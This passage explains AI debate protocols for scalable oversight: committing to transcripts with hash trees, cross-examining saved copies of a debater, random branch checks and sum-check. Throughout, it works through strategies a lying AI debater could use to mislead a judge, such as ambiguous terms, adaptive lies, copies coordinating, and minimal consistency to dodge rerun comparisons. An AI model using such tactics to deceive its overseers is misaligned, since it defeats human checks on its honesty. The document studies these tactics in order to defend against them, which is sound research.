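For example, suppose A claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. The instructions are to go through the numbers in order and add one to a running count at each prime. A gets five by treating 4 as prime.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
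|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| True count | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A's count | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Seven of A's counts are false, but only the entry for 4 doesn't follow from the entry before it. The count goes from 2 to 3 there although 4 is not prime, so B has to challenge that entry. If B challenges the entry for 7 instead, the judge sees the count go from 4 to 5 at a prime number and rules for A.

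B can find this step by carrying out the instructions and looking for the first entry where A's transcript differs from B's. All the earlier entries agree, so the first difference must be a wrong step. If the answer is false, there is always such a step, just as a false count always leads down to a false leaf.

The liar's transcript gives one fixed answer to every question about the computation. Those answers cannot be coherent, because the instructions and the input determine every entry, so the liar must commit to a mistake somewhere in the transcript. B can read the whole transcript before choosing what to challenge, and the liar cannot move the mistake before the judge looks at it.

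In the comparison of resource requirements below, O(T log T) means that the time grows no faster than a constant multiple of T log T, and l is the length of a question put to human judgement.

| | Midpoints | Full transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each debater | O(T log T) | O(T log T) |
| Time for the judge | O(S log T) | O(l log T) |
| Questions for human judgement | a constant number | a constant number |
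| Choices made by B | about log T | one |

Writing everything down takes the honest debater about as much work as the midpoint protocol, because it has to carry out the computation in either case. The main saving is that the judge no longer has to read whole memory states. But the liar can no longer invent only the claims on one path, because it too has to fill in all T entries.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate exactly how many bits the judge reads when the computation is a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the gate's name and three more bits for its output and two inputs. For a circuit of 1,048,576 gates, the judge reads 23 bits, although Alice has written more than a million.

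### Binding a debater to a long record

The judge needs assurance that A won't alter the record after B has chosen an entry. The judge could keep a full copy, but cryptography makes it possible to keep something much shorter. A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short string, such as the 256 bits produced by the standard function SHA-256. It is *collision-resistant* if nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same string.

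A *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, uses such a function to commit someone to a long record with one short string. Suppose the record has eight entries. The debater hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four strings. Repeating the pairing step leaves two strings and then one, called the root, which the debater gives to the judge.

If the judge later asks for entry 5, the debater supplies the entry, the hash of entry 6, the combined hash of entries 7 and 8, and the combined hash of entries 1 to 4. From these the judge can recompute the root:

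H(5–6) = H(H(5), H(6))

H(5–8) = H(H(5–6), H(7–8))

root = H(H(1–4), H(5–8))

If the result matches the root given at the start, the judge accepts that this was the original entry. To pass off a different entry, the debater would have to find a hash collision. Checking one entry in a record of about a million takes only 20 accompanying hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The check shows that the debater has not changed the entry, but not that the entry is true.

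Computer scientists use such commitments in refereed delegation, where a client with little computing power gives a computation to several servers it doesn't trust. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) presents a protocol that gives the client the right answer as long as one server is honest, and a working version for Windows programs.

*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes a protocol in which each of two servers sends a referee a root hash of its machine's final memory. If the hashes differ, the referee asks for hashes from earlier points and uses binary search to find a step before which the servers agree and after which they disagree. One server then supplies the values that the step reads and writes, along with the hashes needed to check them, and the referee reruns that step. This is midpoint commitment with a short hash in place of each memory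 state. An earlier protocol for the same problem needed private channels between the referee and each server, which hashing made unnecessary.

The hash tree can also cover the whole history of the computation. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) builds one over a table of every memory cell at every step. With S cells and T steps, checking an entry takes time proportional to log S + log T. For a million cells and a million steps, the path from an entry to the root has about 40 levels.

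*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) applies refereed delegation to training neural networks. The referee finds the first training step on which two servers disagree, then the first operation they disagree on within that step, and recomputes only that operation. The hashes the servers give in the first search bind them during the second. Hashing a model with eight billion parameters takes about 15 seconds, so the servers save occasional checkpoints instead of hashing after every step, and rerun part of the training if a dispute arises. With 20 checkpoints at each level of the search, the rerun is less than 6% of the original work.

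Arun and colleagues also had to make honest servers produce identical results, bit for bit. Computers round when they add decimals, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different hardware may add in a different order. Even a tiny difference changes the hash completely. The team wrote a library that fixes the order of addition, but it slowed the model they tested by around 60%.

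Debaters writing in ordinary language could never match each other this closely, so comparing hashes would not show where they disagree. A could still give the judge a root hash so the judge would not have to store the text, but A would have to write all of it and B would have to search it for disagreements.

If B saw only the root, a liar could also skip writing a branch and put a random string where its hash should go. The liar couldn't open that branch if asked, but B couldn't know which branch to ask for.

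### Arguments too long to write down

In a version that uses ordinary language, each debater could write a detailed argument that the judge could understand, then read the other's. During the debate, they quote short passages from each other's text. If the honest debater calls a passage unsupported, the liar has to point to the sentences that support it. The honest debater can then search a fixed text for a contradiction or a gap, and the judge needs to read only the quoted passages.

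Some arguments are too long to write out in full, an objection that led Barnes to give up a similar idea. The theory's polynomial-time debaters can write only polynomially long texts, which limits the method to the complexity class MA, where one party writes a proof and a judge who may toss coins checks it. The original hope was to reach PSPACE, which depends on nobody having to write out the whole tree.

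Li and colleagues note that the transcript protocol could settle a recursive debate with a single question to a human. But if every claim has q subclaims and there are d levels, the protocol takes time proportional to qᵈ, which they call infeasible in most cases. A hash tree does not avoid this limit, because computing an honest root requires hashing every leaf.

An honest debater that found the answer by working through the steps can write them down with little extra work. But one that recognised the answer from long experience, as a strong chess player recognises a good move, may have no steps to write down. It would have to construct an argument, and there may be none of manageable length. Requiring full commitment could then leave an honest debater unable to make its case, even though it would have won a debate that followed only one path.

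Debates in practice may still look much like the written version, because much of what people want checked is already in writing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that arguably the most important case for safety is one where a model proposes a plan and argues for it step by step. They give the example of a legal contract, where a human would need to look at only a small, fixed number of sentences however long the contract was.

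They also acknowledge that very capable systems may carry out feasible computations that have no transcript short enough for a human to verify, and they leave open whether an efficient debate could cover those computations.

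## Questioning copies that cannot see the rest of the debate

A debater who has committed to a sentence can often still choose later what it means. Barnes and colleagues ran into this repeatedly in their 2019 debates between people. Their remedy was *cross-examination*, which involves saving a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, then questioning that copy without telling it what has happened since. This gives much of the effect of a full written commitment without anyone having to write out the whole argument.

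### A phrase with two meanings

The 2019 rules gave each debater 250 characters for an argument of two to four claims. That left no room to define terms, which liars exploited. One physics question was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows.

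Suppose the ice weighs 90 kilograms. To float, it has to push aside 90 litres of water. While the bubble is there, those 90 litres might be 70 litres of ice and 20 litres of air. Once the air has escaped and water has filled the hole, all 90 litres are ice. More ice is now under water, but the total displaced is still 90 litres, so nothing spills.

The liar's phrase "its displacement" could refer to either volume.

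| What "displacement" covers | Does it increase? | Would an increase make the water spill? |
|---|---|---|
| the ice only | yes | not necessarily |
| the ice and the air | no | yes |

Each meaning supports only half of the argument. If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the liar says the phrase meant the ice. If the honest debater denies that the water spills, the liar says it meant the ice and the air. Philosophers call this the motte-and-bailey fallacy. The honest debater could explain to the judge that the liar used the phrase differently a round earlier, but Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably. The judge also can't simply rule against whoever is vague, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters is vague too.

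In a simpler example from the prime-counting debate, a liar who claims there are five primes up to 10 says that three are up to 5, which is true, and two are "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the two are 5 and 7, but adding the counts then counts 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, the only prime is 7, so the count of two is false. The opponent has to choose whether to attack the addition or the count, and the right choice depends on which meaning the liar uses.

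### Computations too large to describe

A single question would settle what "between" means, but Barnes and colleagues also describe a case where no manageable number of questions is enough. A computation runs for 2ⁿ steps, and the contents of its memory at any step are longer than the whole debate. The liar claims a false final state. The debaters halve the computation as in the midpoint protocol, but the liar has room to describe each state only loosely, and each description fits a great many exact states.

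This does little harm at the first split. Barnes and colleagues suppose that one exact midpoint follows from the start and a different one leads to the claimed end. The two differ in at least one bit, so the honest debater asks the liar for that bit and opens whichever half the answer makes false.

After another split, the liar may be defending a stretch of the computation whose beginning, middle and end are all vague. Exponentially many exact middle states might follow from some version of the beginning, and exponentially many might lead to some version of the end, even though none does both. The honest debater runs out of questions before it learns which half is wrong. Hashing each state wouldn't help in theory, because a liar with unlimited computing power could find two states with the same hash.

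### Saving a copy

Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues published, cross-examination works like this:

1. A debater makes a statement, and the system saves a copy of the debater as it is at that moment.
2. The opponent later picks the statement and writes a question about it, of up to 200 characters.
3. The saved copy answers in up to 200 characters. It knows the debate up to its own statement and nothing after that.
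4. The opponent can repeat the question a moderate number of times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to quote to the judge.

The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time. The opponent can use the answers to decide which branch to attack. If copies of both debaters agree on a claim, the judge can take it as settled.

Barnes told Filan that, under the rule, a statement in effect means whatever the debater would have said it meant right after writing it. The rule replaced her abandoned plan for a written list of claims. Christiano seems to have mentioned her difficulty to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested asking a version of the debater that lacked the later knowledge.

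Language models are easy to copy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest running the same model several times, or removing the debate's earlier messages from its context. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a debater that erases its opponent's memory of the current context, asks whether some proposition is true, and brings the answer back into the debate. (In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used the word "cross-examination" for written transcripts in which the judge checks one step.)

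### Answering alike or answering differently

When the honest debater asks what "displacement" covers, the liar's saved copy has no information about which half of the argument the honest debater will attack next. If it says only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says the ice and the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If the copies disagree, the honest debater quotes both answers to the judge.

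Answering at random doesn't get the liar out of this. Suppose the copies give their usual answer 60% of the time, each independently of the others. The chance that ten copies give it at least once is

1 − 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 99.99%

When a question has two possible answers, copies will give one of them at least half the time. The probability that at least one of ten copies will give that answer is at least 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. So if the liar relies on the rarer answer in the live debate, the honest debater can almost certainly find a copy that contradicts it.

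Questioning copies will never catch a liar in a contradiction if all its copies answer alike, as the copies of the liar who treats 4 as prime do, at least when the questions are only about counts. Its copies will still say where the extra prime is before the debate has opened any branch, but the honest debater has to recognise that answer as false. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that cross-examination does not solve the problem of a liar breaking a claim into parts when neither debater knows which part is false. A newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, avoids this problem, and the UK AI Security Institute lists it as an open question whether cross-examination can be added to that protocol.

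A liar whose copies disagree loses only if the judge sees that the answers conflict. Conflicts are easier to spot between yes-or-no answers than between free-text answers, which may differ only in wording. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a program that writes yes-or-no questions to test a language model's consistency. The program takes the model's answer to a multiple-choice question and its explanation, and breaks the explanation into short subject-predicate-object statements. It then writes questions whose answers follow from the explanation, and checks whether the model gives those answers.

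A copy of the liar might also avoid committing itself by saying that the question is badly framed and the claim is neither true nor false, much as a medieval respondent could stay safe by doubting everything. Barnes and colleagues reply that a debater needs specific claims to make a case. If a copy has declined to say whether a claim is true, the honest debater can quote this when the liar tries to rely on the claim. The honest debater can also rephrase the question to meet the complaint, and quote the copy if it keeps evading. But some questions really are badly framed, and the judge has to tell which ones. Barnes and colleagues thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still get around the rule.

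### Why separate answers form a table

An adaptive liar's answer to a question q, written σ(q, h), takes advantage of the history h. Cross-examination freezes the history at the moment h₀ when the system saved the copy:

A(q) = σ(q, h₀)

Each question now has one answer, or one most common answer, regardless of what else the opponent has asked. That makes A an assignment in the sense defined earlier. Nobody has written it down, and the liar may have worked out only a few of its entries, but the honest debater can find any entry by asking the corresponding question.

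But the assignment may not be coherent. Suppose the guesser puts three questions to three separate copies of the word-guessing cheat, who always keeps the larger group of the seven possible words.

| Question | Words that fit "yes" | Copy's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it fly? | bat, owl, hawk, wasp | yes |
| Is it a mammal? | bat, cow, dog, pig | yes |
| Does the word contain a "w"? | cow, owl, hawk, wasp | yes |

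Any two of these answers fit some word. A bat is a flying mammal, "owl" is a flying animal with a "w", and "cow" is a mammal with a "w". But no word on the list fits all three. If the guesser had put the questions to a single player one after another, the player would have changed its second answer to no and kept its answers consistent. A player who had a word in mind would pass either test. A cheating player can pass both only by choosing a word at the start, which would mean it was no longer cheating.

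### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination expands the class of questions debate can settle in theory from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer could check in exponential time. It contains all of PSPACE and is probably much larger.

For example, a short program might describe a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points, some of them linked. Can every point be coloured red, green or blue so that no two linked points share a colour? If so, a list of each point's colour would prove it, but the list would have about 10³⁰ entries.

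Suppose Alice claims that such a colouring exists. In an ordinary debate, Bob names two linked points and Alice tells him their colours. She can always give two different colours, so she never gets caught, even if no such colouring exists.

With cross-examination, Bob asks one copy of Alice about one point and another copy about the other. Neither copy knows what the other was asked, so their answers come from a fixed table of colours. If no valid colouring exists, every possible table gives some pair of linked points the same colour. Bob names that pair, and the judge only has to compare two colours. If Alice's copies choose colours at random, Bob can ask several of them about a single point until two disagree. An honest Alice's copies can agree without talking to one another by all using the first valid colouring in alphabetical order.

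The same method works for the enormous computation. The copies' most common answers to questions like "What is bit 7 of the state at step 1,000?" form a table of exact states. The honest debater treats this table as though the liar had written it, and keeps narrowing to the false half until a single wrong step remains. If the liar then gives the table's bits for that step, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If the liar changes a bit, the honest debater quotes a copy that gave the original bit.

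This result closely parallels a theorem about interactive proofs, in which a judge with limited computing power questions provers with unlimited power. With one prover, the judge can solve the problems in PSPACE. With two or more provers who cannot talk to one another once the questioning starts, the judge can solve the problems in NEXP, which is the theorem known as MIP = NEXP. Police interview suspects in separate rooms for the same reason. In debate, Bob points the judge to the bad link in the network. The provers in the theorem are all on the same side, so none of them tells the judge where to look, and a judge who picked links at random would almost certainly miss a single bad one. The theorem therefore needs an elaborate encoding that spreads any error over many places.

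Separating the players adds computational power in other games too. One of the hardest problems in NEXP is deciding whether a team of partly informed players has a strategy with a positive expected reward. Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2007), in *Competition Adds Complexity*, proved that the problem becomes harder when two such teams compete. Debate with cross-examination may therefore be able to solve problems beyond NEXP, and Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, lists NEXP only as a lower bound.

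Barnes stressed to Filan that the claim covers only optimal play on problems where both debaters know the answer. One commenter on Hubinger's post argued that no physical machine could play optimally on problems this hard, so we can learn little about real systems from a safety argument based on optimal play. Another replied that knowing what would happen under optimal play is still useful, just as a proof that a learning algorithm converges under ideal conditions is some reason to trust it.

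The argument needs an opponent with unlimited computing power only to find the false entry among 10³⁰ others. The rest applies even to weak debaters, because a copy cannot fit its answer to a branch that it doesn't know about.

### Copies as dice

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use copies to stop a debater from controlling random outcomes. They consider a computation whose steps are partly random, for instance because people's judgements vary. At each step, debater A states the probability that the next bit is 1. A then asks a copy of B for a random number between 0 and 1, and B asks a copy of A for another. The bit is 1 if the fractional part of their sum is no larger than the stated probability. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, which has a fractional part of 0.3, so a stated probability of 0.75 gives a 1. Neither copy knows the other's number, so neither side can control the result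 as long as the other side's number is truly random.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) calls B the cross-examiner because B can stop the debate at any step by disputing A's probability. In one example, A reviews studies of caffeine and learning and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in one of them. If B disputes this, human raters look at the study, and A wins if close to 75% of them find the flaw.

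### Versions for people

Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues proposed two substitutes.

In the first, the debaters rewind if Bob gives Alice an answer she didn't expect. They go back to the round she asked about, Bob confirms his answer, and they replay from there. If the debaters reach the end without rewinding, each could predict every answer that mattered, which is as good as if they had committed to their answers in advance. This relies on good faith, because a debater who expects to lose could keep rewinding forever.

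The other version uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside. If Alice suspects that Bob has adjusted an answer to suit the debate, she can challenge it. Bob's partner then reads the debate up to that answer, including any private notes Bob made, and answers the same question. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins the debate.

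Barnes and colleagues hadn't tried the team version. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team that rates its chances below 50% should challenge immediately. Another commenter suggested a yes-or-no question, with Alice's team winning only if Bob and his partner disagree. Bob's team could then make sure their answers match by agreeing to always say yes, unless the questioner randomly reversed the wording.

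Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination in general "seems to help in practice". They based this on their own debates, held while they were still changing the rules, and did not report win rates for debates with and without it.

### Honest copies that disagree

A rule that punishes contradictions can also hurt honest debaters. One commenter on the write-up imagined an honest argument where x means 4 in one place and 2 in another, because the debater squares it only in some steps. This case is fairly harmless, since the saved copy has the statement's context and can specify which value of x applies. Another commenter worried about obscure questions, such as whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Two honest copies might well answer such a question differently.

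Letting a debater choose which answer to quote makes this worse. If an honest debater's copies slip up 5% of the time, the chance of at least one slip in ten answers is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the liar can quote only the slip. Showing the judge all ten answers would help, because a nine-to-one split suggests a slip and an even split suggests a debater with no settled view.

### Copies that agree on a lie

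Copies of a model have the same weights, so they may all arrive at the same false answer without communicating, as suspects can when they have agreed on a story beforehand. This is less of a problem in a debate than it may seem, because if every copy tells the same lie, its flaw stays in the same place, though the opponent still has to find it.

A more serious problem would arise if the copies could guess from the question how the debate had gone and use that to coordinate an adaptive lie. If the honest debater asks, "When you said the water would spill, did your 'displacement' include the air?", the copy can tell that the claim about spilling is being challenged. The formula A(q) still holds, but the question q now contains part of the debate's history. The honest debater can avoid this by asking a neutral question before choosing which branch to attack, or by using the same wording for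 every branch.

Shared weights can also help the honest debater. The argument of Barnes and colleagues relies on the two debaters being copies of each other, so that the honest one knows what the liar's copies will say. A commenter doubted this because two copies racing to solve separate puzzles would each study their own and know little about the other's. The reply, which came with "a fair amount of uncertainty" about such details, was that the debaters could share activations (the intermediate values that a network computes) as well as weights, which would amount to consulting one model twice. If the argument is short, the honest debater can ask the copies instead of predicting what they will say.

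### Rock, paper, scissors in teams

Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game with cross-examination has no equilibrium. A dishonest debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of itself, but it also needs to agree with its own saved copies. The researchers compared this to rock, paper, scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another. Teammates must make the same move or lose, and they have no secret way to coordinate.

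If a team always plays rock, the other team can beat it by always playing paper. If the team-mates each choose at random, they match only a third of the time. A team that always plays rock then beats them in seven games out of nine, six because they fail to match and one because they both play scissors.

The same thing happens with any other mixture. Whatever one team does, the other can do better than break even with some fixed move, because a fixed move always matches and the randomising team sometimes fails to. The two teams can't both do better than break even in a zero-sum game, so no pair of team strategies is stable.

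An equilibrium exists if each player can change only their own strategy. When all four choose at random, nobody gains by switching alone. But *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding this kind of equilibrium is PPAD-complete in general, which most computer scientists take to mean that no efficient algorithm exists. Copies of a model also don't change one at a time, since training alters the weights they all share. The team version is therefore probably the better guide to what training would do, and it suggests that training could cycle through dishonest strategies without settling on one.

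An honest debater doesn't have to be unpredictable, and its copies agree because they all report the same facts. If honesty does at least as well as its opponent against every possible lie, two honest debaters are in equilibrium. The worry applies mainly to debates where some lie can beat honesty, and to training before the debaters have discovered that no lie can.

### The perpetual motion machine

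In 2024, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind discussed cross-examination in the comments on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* with a critic who writes as bhauth. The critic imagined an inventor with a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. An engineer has to argue against the inventor in front of a boss who has never heard of perpetual motion. The inventor plugs something in, the box produces a little electricity, and the boss is convinced.

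One of Shah's suggestions was to cross-examine the inventor to show that in other contexts the inventor would agree such machines are impossible. The critic pointed out that both debaters are the same AI, so this would be true of both. Shah replied that this doesn't matter, because only the dishonest debater changes its answer between contexts. The critic asked why someone who has an honest strategy wouldn't put the question directly to it. Shah answered that nobody needs one beforehand. Shah's reason was that penalising inconsistency gives an advantage to any debater that answers honestly, so training should favour honesty.

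The critic objected that the debater would then have two goals, to win for its assigned side and to avoid changing its position on subarguments. The critic called the second goal "ill-defined". Do all subarguments count equally? Can a debater merge several into one to reduce the penalty? What if many of them depend on a single claim further down?

The rules of Barnes and colleagues avoid some of this because they don't score consistency separately. The opponent may quote a contradiction as evidence, and a debater should lose if the judge finds compelling evidence that it has lied. The judge still has to decide which contradictions are evidence of lying. One commenter on their write-up expected a cornered debater to start arguing that the point was irrelevant.

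Much also depends on how much the copy forgets. In the 2019 rules, the copy remembers everything up to its own statement, including which side it is defending, so the inventor's copy could keep insisting that this box works. Shah's suggestion seems to involve questioning the same model outside that role. If the model chose its side freely, a different answer outside the debate is good evidence that it was lying. If the experimenters assigned the sides, a different answer may show only which debater had to defend the falsehood, and it becomes much harder to answer the critic's question about why anyone needs the debate.

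## Random branch checks and spot verification by the judge

Most of the defences so far rely on an opponent who can recognise a false branch and open it. A judge without such an opponent could choose branches at random. The liar cannot adapt to a choice that hasn't been made yet, but a random choice is much less likely to find the flaw than one made by an informed opponent.

### One random descent

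Suppose a liar defends a false main claim with an argument that forms a binary tree with 1,024 leaves, so ten splits lead from the main claim to a leaf. Whenever the liar splits a false claim, it makes one half false and the other true. The judge tosses a coin at each split to decide which half to open.

Each toss has one chance in two of opening the false half. If it opens the true half, the liar can tell the truth from then on and the judge will find nothing wrong. The judge therefore reaches a false leaf only if all ten tosses go against the liar:

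(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

The liar's chance of being caught is the same whether it fixed the false leaf beforehand or chose a false half at each split. Either way, it has to state both halves before the coin toss, which is equally likely to select either one for checking.

Larger lies are easier to find. In the prime-counting debate, the errors for the two halves of a range add up to the error for the whole, so a fair coin opens a half whose error is, on average, half as large. At a leaf, the liar's count can be wrong by at most 1, since the judge would reject any count other than 0 or 1. It follows that

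chance of reaching a false leaf ≥ total error / number of leaves

In the earlier debate over how many of 1,048,576 numbers are prime, the correct count was 82,025. A liar who claims 82,026 can keep its risk of exposure in a random descent below one in a million. If it claims 100,000 instead, it has to hide an error of 17,975, so each descent has at least a 1.7% chance of exposing it, and 174 descents have a 95% chance. This holds for adaptive liars too, because the average error halves at every toss however the liar divides it.

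Barnes and Christiano suggest that when debaters cannot locate flaws themselves, debate may verify no more than random search can. We could then trust an argument only if it is small enough to search, or if it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

### Repeating the check

If one leaf in 1,024 is false, the judge needs about 3,070 independent draws for a 95% chance of finding it. If 32 are false, about 95 draws are enough. Both figures come from solving

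1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.95

where p is the share of false leaves and n is the number of draws.

Making 3,070 draws from a tree with 1,024 leaves is wasteful because many draws repeat earlier ones. The judge could instead open every leaf once, in 1,024 separate runs of the debate. Whether this works depends heavily on whether the liar must keep the same account across runs.

- A liar who committed to the whole tree loses for certain, because the false leaf stays where it is.
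- If a fresh copy of the liar takes part in each run and picks a false leaf at random, the judge has about a 63% chance of hitting one.
- A liar who sees which leaves the judge has already opened can put the falsehood on one of those. Only the first check puts it at risk, with a chance of 1 in 1,024.

### Comparing reruns

The judge can also compare answers from fresh copies of the liar without checking any leaf. Suppose ten copies each state the counts for the two halves at the first split, and each tosses a coin to decide which half to falsify. All ten choose the same half with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/512, so the judge sees a contradiction with probability 511/512, or about 99.8%. Ten random descents to a leaf would expose the same liar only about 1% of the time.

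A liar can avoid contradicting itself at this split with almost no effort by always falsifying the lower half. Comparison therefore catches liars who improvise at random, but not those who improvise by a fixed rule.

A liar that chooses at random which half to falsify can also protect itself with very little consistency. Suppose the ten runs follow independent random paths. In every run, the liar falsifies the same half at each of the first five splits it lies about, and chooses at random only below that. It has to remember only five choices in a tree with 1,023 splits. Two runs can contradict each other only if both reach the false claim five splits down. Each run has a 1/32 chance of reaching it, so the chance that both runs in a given pair do is 1/1,024. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so the chance of any contradiction is below 4.4%.

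The judge can make the comparison stricter by sending all ten runs down the same path, or by cutting the ranges in different places. Varying the cuts would expose the liar described earlier who always puts the extra prime in the longer part. The liar who treats 4 as prime would pass every such test. Comparing runs forces a liar to be consistent only in the answers the judge compares, so a liar who can predict which answers those are can improvise the rest.

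### Spreading one lie almost everywhere

A judge who checks at random needs an encoding that spreads a single error over many places, as in the theorem about separated provers. The best-known such method is the sum-check protocol, which the textbook chapter *Low Degree and Multilinear Extensions* credits to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. It lets a verifier check the sum of a formula over an enormous number of inputs with help from a single untrusted prover.

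MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, illustrates the sumcheck protocol with the formula f(x, y) = x + y. All arithmetic is modulo 7, so the only numbers are 0 to 6 and counting returns to 0 after 6. For example, 5 + 3 = 1. If x and y can each be 0 or 1, the formula's four values are 0, 1, 1 and 2, which add up to 4. In the example, a lying prover claims that they add up to 5.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over y, written as a formula in x. The true formula is 2x + 1, which gives 1 and 3 for x = 0 and x = 1. The liar needs two values that add up to 5, so it sends 3x + 1, which gives 1 and 4.
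2. The verifier picks x at random from all seven numbers, and gets 5. The liar's formula gives 16, which is 2 modulo 7. The liar must now defend the claim that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 2, although the true sum is 4.
3. The verifier asks for a formula in y. The true one is 5 + y. The liar makes up 2y, whose values for y = 0 and y = 1 are 0 and 2, and these add up to 2 as required.
4. The verifier picks y at random and gets 3. The liar's formula gives 6. The verifier works out f(5, 3) itself, finds that it is 1, and rejects the claim.

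The liar adapted its second formula to the verifier's first choice, and its answers passed both addition tests. In MIT's example, a cheating prover can likewise pass every check between rounds and still fail the final check against the real formula.

An ordinary debate would have let the verifier choose only x = 0 or x = 1. The liar's first formula is correct at x = 0, so that choice would have let it off. But two different straight lines modulo 7 meet at no more than one point, so at least six of the seven possible choices leave the liar with another false claim. The same is true in the next round. The liar's best chance of getting through is

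1/7 + (6/7 × 1/7) = 13/49, or about 27%

A liar with a complete false account does no better. Suppose it commits to a table that is correct except that f(1, 1) is 3 instead of 2. The simplest formula that fits this table is x + y + xy, which differs from x + y whenever neither x nor y is 0. One false value among the table's four therefore makes the formula wrong at 36 of the 49 possible points, so this liar also survives with probability 13/49.

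For a formula with m variables, in which no variable is raised to a power above d, the probability that the verifier accepts a false sum is at most md/|F|, where |F| is the number of values the arithmetic uses. Twenty variables that can each be 0 or 1 give 1,048,576 inputs. If d is 1 and |F| is about 2¹²⁸, a common size in practice, a liar succeeds with probability at most about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. In a tree with the same number of leaves, a single random descent would miss one false leaf more than 99.9999% of the time.

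Apart from evaluating the formula at one point, the verifier's work grows only with the number of variables. An honest prover has to do about as much work as calculating the sum, which is roughly proportional to the number of inputs.

### Why human judgement breaks the encoding

Sum-check is the main technique in the proof that a single prover can convince a weak judge of any true claim in PSPACE. If it worked for ordinary questions, there would be little need for a second debater. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that such methods need a mathematically precise task, whereas the feedback that matters in training often comes from people. We can ask a person a question and record the answer, but we have no formula for how they reached it. The main theorems about interactive proofs are false in general when a computation can consult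 such a black box.

The problem appears in the last step of sum-check, where the verifier had to work out f(5, 3) although the original question involved only zeros and ones. This is easy when f comes from a logical formula, because the verifier can extend the formula to other numbers by replacing "y and z" with y × z, "y or z" with y + z − yz, and "not y" with 1 − y. These expressions agree with ordinary logic on zeros and ones, and they also give an answer when y is 5.

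Nothing similar is available for the question "Does this study contain a clear methodological flaw?" A computer can store the study as a string of zeros and ones, but nobody can say what a rater would think of a study in which one of those bits was a 5. Made-up answers for such cases would almost certainly not fit the smooth formula that makes the check work.

A competing debater points the judge to the flaw, so the encoding is unnecessary and the judge only has to ask a person an ordinary question about one step.

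This puts a heavy burden on the opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. It develops single-prover proofs that are meant to work even when the computation uses human judgement or an external database. A competing debater may therefore not be the only substitute for the algebra.

### How little the judge has to read

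Once an opponent is pointing out errors, random checks add almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show this in *Debate is efficient with your time*.

The gate-by-gate check described earlier can be extended to the judge's own work. After the debate, Alice writes out the steps the judge would take to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a mistake in them.

The judge must also read a minimum number of bits. After reading a bit, the judge can look in one of two places next, depending on the bit's value, so a judge who reads q bits has fewer than 2^q places it could ever look. If the right answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must be able to look at any of them. For a question of 1,048,576 bits, that takes at least 20 reads.

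A judge who tosses coins, and who may be wrong up to a third of the time, needs at least 17 reads. The proof uses pairs of questions that differ in one bit and have opposite answers, with a debate for each pair that would be valid for both. A judge who doesn't read the crucial bit gives the same verdict on both questions and gets one wrong. With fewer than 17 reads, the judge misses the crucial bit for at least seven-eighths of the pairs, and so errs on at least seven-sixteenths of the questions.

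So randomness can save the judge about three of 20 bits, while an informed opponent saves it from searching a million places. This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The team leaves open how much a judge must read when the debaters are weaker or when the answer depends on human values.

### Checking a judgement that people disagree about

The judge's final check is harder when people disagree. For such cases, the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has debater A state probabilities that B can dispute, as in the caffeine example. The protocol sets exact limits for a dispute:

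1. B makes its own estimate of each probability by predicting what raters would say. It stops the debate if its estimate differs from A's by 1/(2d) or more.
2. If B stops the debate, the judge collects r = 192d² ln 100 human ratings of that one step. A loses if the share of yes answers differs from its stated probability by 1/(4d) or more, and otherwise wins.
3. If B never stops the debate, the result of the last step is the verdict.

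The number d is 150K, rounded up, where K measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in people's judgements. If K is 1, shifting every probability by up to one percentage point shifts the probability of a final yes by less than one point.

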